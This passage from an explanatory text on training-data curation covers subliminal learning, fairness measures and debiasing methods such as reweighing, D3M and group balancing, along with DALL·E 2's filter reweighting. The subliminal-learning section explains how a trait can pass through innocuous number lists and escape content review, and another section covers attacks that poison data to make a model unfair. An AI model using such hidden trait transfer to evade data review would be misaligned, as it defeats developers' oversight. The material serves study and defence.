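Even a perfect checker can leave a dataset skewed toward easy problems. If a model solves 90 per cent of easy problems and 1 per cent of hard ones, and tries equal numbers of each, 99 per cent of the correct solutions are to easy problems. Training on them would mostly teach the model what it can already do. Developers can limit the number of solutions they keep per problem, or have the model attempt hard problems more often.

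### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking the content of synthetic data may not reveal everything a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, for example by telling it in a prompt that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". When they fine-tuned a second model on these numbers, it sometimes acquired the trait, although the data contained no reference to cats. They called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when the two models shared a base model.

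A short calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose both models start from parameters θ₀ and the teacher's trait comes from a small change, Δ. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · Δ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Training the student to copy that output with a squared loss and learning rate η moves its parameters by η(g · Δ)g. The part of this movement that lies along the teacher's change is proportional to

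η (g · Δ)²

which is never negative. Whatever the input, copying the teacher pulls the student toward the teacher's parameters or leaves it where it was in that direction. If the student starts from a different base, its gradients differ from the teacher's and the square disappears, so the pull can go either way.

The calculation doesn't show that the pull is strong enough to matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through a small number of added parameters, so the effect may depend on the training method as well as the base model. The paper reviews positive results with GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. It tests its explanation only on models with public parameters, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes its models for customers.

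In either case, nobody can establish that such a dataset is safe by reading it, because the same list of numbers can be harmless to one learner and pass on a trait to another. Keyword filters, quality classifiers and human reviewers judge the list without considering which learner will train on it, so they cannot detect this difference. A developer who buys or downloads synthetic data also needs to know which model wrote them, and should test the trained model for traits unrelated to the data's apparent subject.

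## Changing the data to make a model fairer

A model can be accurate on average and still make far more mistakes on one group of people than on another. Researchers have tried to correct this with the same edits that raise accuracy, mainly trimming, relabelling and reweighting. They first have to choose a measure of fairness, because an edit that improves one measure can worsen another.

### Three measures of fairness

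Suppose a model answers yes or no for each person, and each person also has a recorded label of yes or no.

- Demographic parity means that the model answers yes equally often in every group.
- Equalised odds means that, among people whose label is yes, the model answers yes equally often in every group, and that the same holds among people whose label is no. Equal opportunity requires only the first half.
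- Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The groups often combine a class with an attribute, such as blond men.

These measures can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan. A perfect model lends to exactly those people, so it satisfies equalised odds and has a worst-group accuracy of 100 per cent, but its acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women. To reach demographic parity with the same number of loans, it must refuse 10 men who would repay and accept 10 women who wouldn't, which lowers its accuracy to 90 per cent. It then accepts all the women who would repay but only 83 per cent of the men who would, which violates equal opportunity.

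Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, prove that making a perfect model fairer lowers its accuracy. If the number of yes answers stays fixed, each point by which the gap between two groups' rates of yes answers shrinks lowers accuracy by at least 2pq points, where p and q are the groups' shares of the population. With groups of equal size, that is half a point. The law sometimes requires people to accept such a loss. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers may not charge women less than men, although men have more traffic accidents.

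### How data produce unequal errors

One cause of unfairness is having too few examples of a group. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, has 22,880 training images of blond women and 1,387 of blond men, so a model that predicts hair colour can do well by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair. Trimming the larger groups or giving the smaller ones more weight makes this shortcut less useful, but adding information about blond men requires more photographs of them.

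Labels can also be biased. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose past clients favoured white men for senior posts. Relabelling could repair such records only if someone knew which decisions were wrong, but reweighting can weaken the link between group and label without that knowledge.

A third cause is features that predict less well for some groups. A credit history reveals little about someone who has always paid in cash. Trimming, relabelling and reweighting cannot supply the missing information, so the developer has to find another feature.

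Deleting the column that records the group, the most obvious edit, often achieves little. On US census data, Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree to predict high incomes. The gap between men and women in its predictions was 16.48 points with the sex column and 16.65 without it. Other columns can reveal a person's sex, such as the one that records whether the person is a husband or a wife. On Dutch census data, however, deleting the sex column cut the gap from 34.91 to 17.92 points.

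### Making group and label independent

Kamiran and Calders' reweighing method gives each example the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. Suppose an employer hired 10 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men.

| People | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
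| Hired women | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Other women | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |
| Hired men | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 | 20 |
| Other men | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |

Both weighted hiring rates are now 40 per cent, the same as the overall rate.

Massaging and preferential sampling are two alternatives to reweighing. Massaging changes the labels of the people whom a preliminary model scores closest to the borderline. In this example, it relabels 10 rejected women as hired and 10 hired men as rejected. Preferential sampling duplicates and deletes the records of borderline people to match the weighted numbers in the table. On the US census data, preferential sampling cut a decision tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points and its accuracy from 86.05 to 84.3 per cent. Reweighing generally offered a worse trade-off between the gap and accuracy than either alternative.

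Equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal rates in the predictions. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) points out that the method assumes predictions come reasonably close to the labels. Suppose that after weighting, the hiring rate is 70 per cent for men with high test scores and 10 per cent for men with low ones, and that half the men have high scores. For women the score is uninformative, and the rate is 40 per cent at either level. Both groups then have an overall rate of 40 per cent. But a model that can tell the groups apart, and predicts hiring whenever the chance exceeds 50 per cent, will accept half the men and no women. In a large network, the weights may also have little effect by the end of training.

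### Influence on a fairness gap

To aim influence scores at fairness, researchers replace the validation loss with a fairness gap f, measured on the validation set:

fairness score of z = (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g

For demographic parity, f is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. For equal opportunity, f is the difference between their average losses on people whose label is yes. These averages replace the original measures, which count yes-or-no predictions and so have no useful gradient. A negative score means that removing the example should narrow the gap.

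Suppose the model trained on 1, 2, 3, 2 and 12 serves two groups, whose true values are 2 and 5. Its estimate is 4, so with the loss ½(θ − z)² the groups' losses are 2 and 0.5, a gap of 1.5. The 12 has a fairness score of −4.8, which means that removing it should reduce the gap by about 4.8. Removing it moves the estimate to 2, which lowers the first group's loss to 0 but raises the second's to 4.5, so the gap reverses and triples. Closing the gap requires a reduction of only 1.5, so it is better to reduce the 12's weight by 31 per cent (1.5/4.8), which leaves a gap of about 0.1.

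Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, choose such partial reductions for a whole dataset. If r_i is the share of its weight that example i loses, they minimise Σ r_i subject to three conditions:

- The estimated changes in the fairness gap add up to exactly enough to close it.
- The estimated changes in the validation loss add up to zero or less.
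- Every r_i lies between 0 and 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Li and Liu prove that under mild conditions some set of reductions narrows the gap without raising the loss, according to the influence estimates. One condition is that the gradients of the gap and the validation loss are not parallel. It fails if the model already has the lowest possible validation loss, because the gradient of that loss is then zero.

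Li and Liu tested the method on four tables of data about people or communities, with logistic regression on all four and small neural networks on two. In most cases fairness improved and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, while in a few fairness improved a lot but accuracy fell slightly. Kamiran and Calders' methods were less reliable and sometimes made equal opportunity worse. Influence estimates became less accurate when Li and Liu removed 250 examples at once, so they added two settings to correct for this and tuned them on the validation set. *IFFair* (2025) also weights examples by influence, and reports better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than earlier preprocessing methods on seven datasets.

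Trimming is a cruder alternative. In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) removed up to 5 per cent of the training data from four datasets by fairness score. This narrowed the demographic parity gap substantially, while random removal did not. When they trimmed by the ordinary influence score to raise accuracy, it rose much on only one dataset, by 10 per cent. They also trained a plain logistic regression on 18,000 Californian income records from 2014 and tested it on records that were later, from Michigan, or both. Removing 600 training records made it about as fair as specialised methods. The validation set came from the new population, so the method requires some labelled data from the place and time of use.

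They also tested trimming as a defence against attackers who add training examples to make a model unfair. The table gives the demographic parity gap, whose sign shows which group the model favours, followed by accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | German credit | Compas (reoffending) | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.117 / 67.0 | −0.281 / 65.2 | 0.371 / 66.8 |
| After an attack on random targets | −0.029 / 65.5 | −0.060 / 63.0 | 0.225 / 65.7 |
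| The same, trimmed | 0.000 / 65.0 | −0.082 / 64.3 | 0.090 / 61.6 |
| After an attack on chosen targets | 0.268 / 66.5 | 0.168 / 65.2 | 0.501 / 66.5 |
| The same, trimmed | 0.005 / 65.0 | 0.048 / 65.4 | 0.142 / 65.7 |

Trimming narrowed the gap in five of the six cases. But only two of the attacks had widened it, so the results are stronger evidence that trimming reduces unfairness than that it defends against attacks. Accuracy fell in four cases, once by 4.1 points, although Chhabra and colleagues write that trimming does not sacrifice accuracy. Yang and colleagues' trimming of text data, however, improved both accuracy and fairness.

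### Balancing groups

Much of the research on worst-group accuracy changes the learner. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), for instance, gives more weight during training to groups with higher current loss. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared Group DRO with two simple edits to the data. One trims every group to the size of the smallest, and the other draws training examples equally often from each group.

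Averaged over four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5 per cent with no edit, 78.8 with trimming, 78.4 with equal sampling and 80.5 with group DRO. Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a word such as "never" often signals a contradiction. On the other three datasets, trimming averaged 82.2 and group DRO 81.3. Trimming also made training about seven times faster.

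Trimming to equal groups leaves only 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images, or 3.4 per cent. Idrissi and colleagues acknowledge that needing so few images suggests the task is easy for a pretrained network. They found trimming more robust than equal sampling in long training runs. Without strong regularisation, the score fell by 1.5 points with trimming and by 12 with equal sampling, which is consistent with the fading effect of weighting in large networks. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for trimming. It proves that when extreme values are common, balancing reduces worst-group error for a classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples.

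Balancing deletes examples at random from the larger groups, but only some of them may do harm. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, pick out the harmful ones:

1. Use TRAK to estimate how much each training example helps each validation example.
2. Average these scores within each validation group.
3. Combine the group averages, giving group k a weight proportional to e^(L_k), where L_k is its average loss, so that groups with high losses count for more.
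4. Remove every training example whose combined score is negative, and retrain.

They also retested balancing and group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy in both studies. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

| Method | CelebA hair, 2021 | CelebA hair, 2024 | Waterbirds, 2021 | Waterbirds, 2024 | MultiNLI, 2021 | MultiNLI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
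| No edit | 79.7 | 45.9 | 85.5 | 57.9 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| Trim to equal groups | 85.6 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 85.5 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| Sample groups equally | 84.3 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 90.6 | 87.1 | 72.5 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| D3M | – | 90.0 | – | 87.2 | – | 76.0 |

The retest supports Idrissi and colleagues' main finding, including the exception for MultiNLI. D3M did well on all three datasets, although it used group labels only in the validation set.

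D3M's gain depends heavily on the baseline. On Waterbirds, D3M scored 29.3 points above the model trained on unedited data in Jain and colleagues' experiment, but that same score is only 1.7 points above the equivalent model in Idrissi and colleagues' earlier study. Idrissi and colleagues had tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The two studies may differ in other ways, but this careful tuning probably accounts for much of the difference.

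A further test of D3M used a model that predicts whether celebrities are young or old. D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7 to 75.6 per cent by removing about 10,000 images, whereas trimming the groups to equal size would remove 30,000. Sampling the groups equally also gave 75.6 per cent, without removing any images. Many of the images D3M flagged most strongly had wrong labels, such as a person with platinum blond hair recorded as grey-haired, so part of its benefit may come from ordinary data cleaning. D3M also takes much more computation than balancing, because TRAK typically averages over 100 models, each trained on half the data. The main comparison doesn't report average accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the other groups lost.

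### The DALL·E 2 content filter

Editing data for a purpose other than fairness can also change the balance between groups. Before OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, it used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set the classifiers to miss as few of these images as possible. They removed roughly 5 per cent of the pictures, most of them harmless.

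OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a side effect of filtering training data. The company trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. OpenAI suggested that the original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering may be biased.

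To repair the balance, OpenAI trained another classifier to tell whether an image came from the full or the filtered dataset. An image that the classifier gives a probability s of coming from the full dataset gets a weight of s/(1 − s), the same importance weight that can be used to match web text to a reference set. Suppose half of the images show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cat images and 75 per cent of the dog images. Dogs make up a third of the remaining images. An ideal classifier would give each remaining dog image a weight of 1.5 and each cat image 0.75, which restores the original balance. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier because a strong one might have learned the filter's rule instead of the broad categories the filter had reduced.

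With the weights, "woman" appeared about 1 per cent less often than in the full data and "man" about 1 per cent more often. These figures describe the weighted captions, not the images a model generates. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, and reports that the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts OpenAI had found.

The repair could only restore the balance of the original data, and a model trained on that data already produced mostly men for the prompt "a ceo". To go further, OpenAI kept the training data the same and changed how the finished system handles prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

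### Missing group labels and biased labels

Nearly all these methods need group labels, which record the group each example belongs to. Reweighing and balancing need them for every training example, but D3M and the method of Wang, Wu and He (2022), which weights examples by influence, need them only for a validation set. The validation labels matter most. When Idrissi and colleagues assumed no group labels were available and chose settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method.

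Jain and colleagues also propose a version of D3M that estimates the groups by finding validation examples that depend on unusual training data. It scored 83.8 on CelebA hair, 81.0 on Waterbirds and 75.0 on MultiNLI, although for MultiNLI they inspected the candidate groupings and chose the one that separated sentences with and without negation. In general, the problem can't be solved without some idea of which groups matter, because any imperfect model has zero accuracy on a group that contains only its mistakes.

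Biased labels are harder to deal with, because the validation and test sets usually share the bias. Suppose 30 of the 50 women and 30 of the 50 men in the hiring example were qualified, but the employer hired only 10 of the qualified women. Measured against these decisions, a model that reproduces them exactly satisfies equalised odds and has 100 per cent accuracy, but it accepts every qualified man and only a third of the qualified women. A model that accepts everyone who is qualified has 80 per cent accuracy, because it disagrees with the employer's errors. An influence score computed on such a validation set would favour the first model.

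Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. They insist on it anyway, because any alternative would require assumptions about which labels are wrong. Reweighing to equal hiring rates also relies on an assumption, that the two groups are equally qualified. In this example 60 per cent of each group was qualified, so the assumption is true, but the weights set both hiring rates at 40 per cent.
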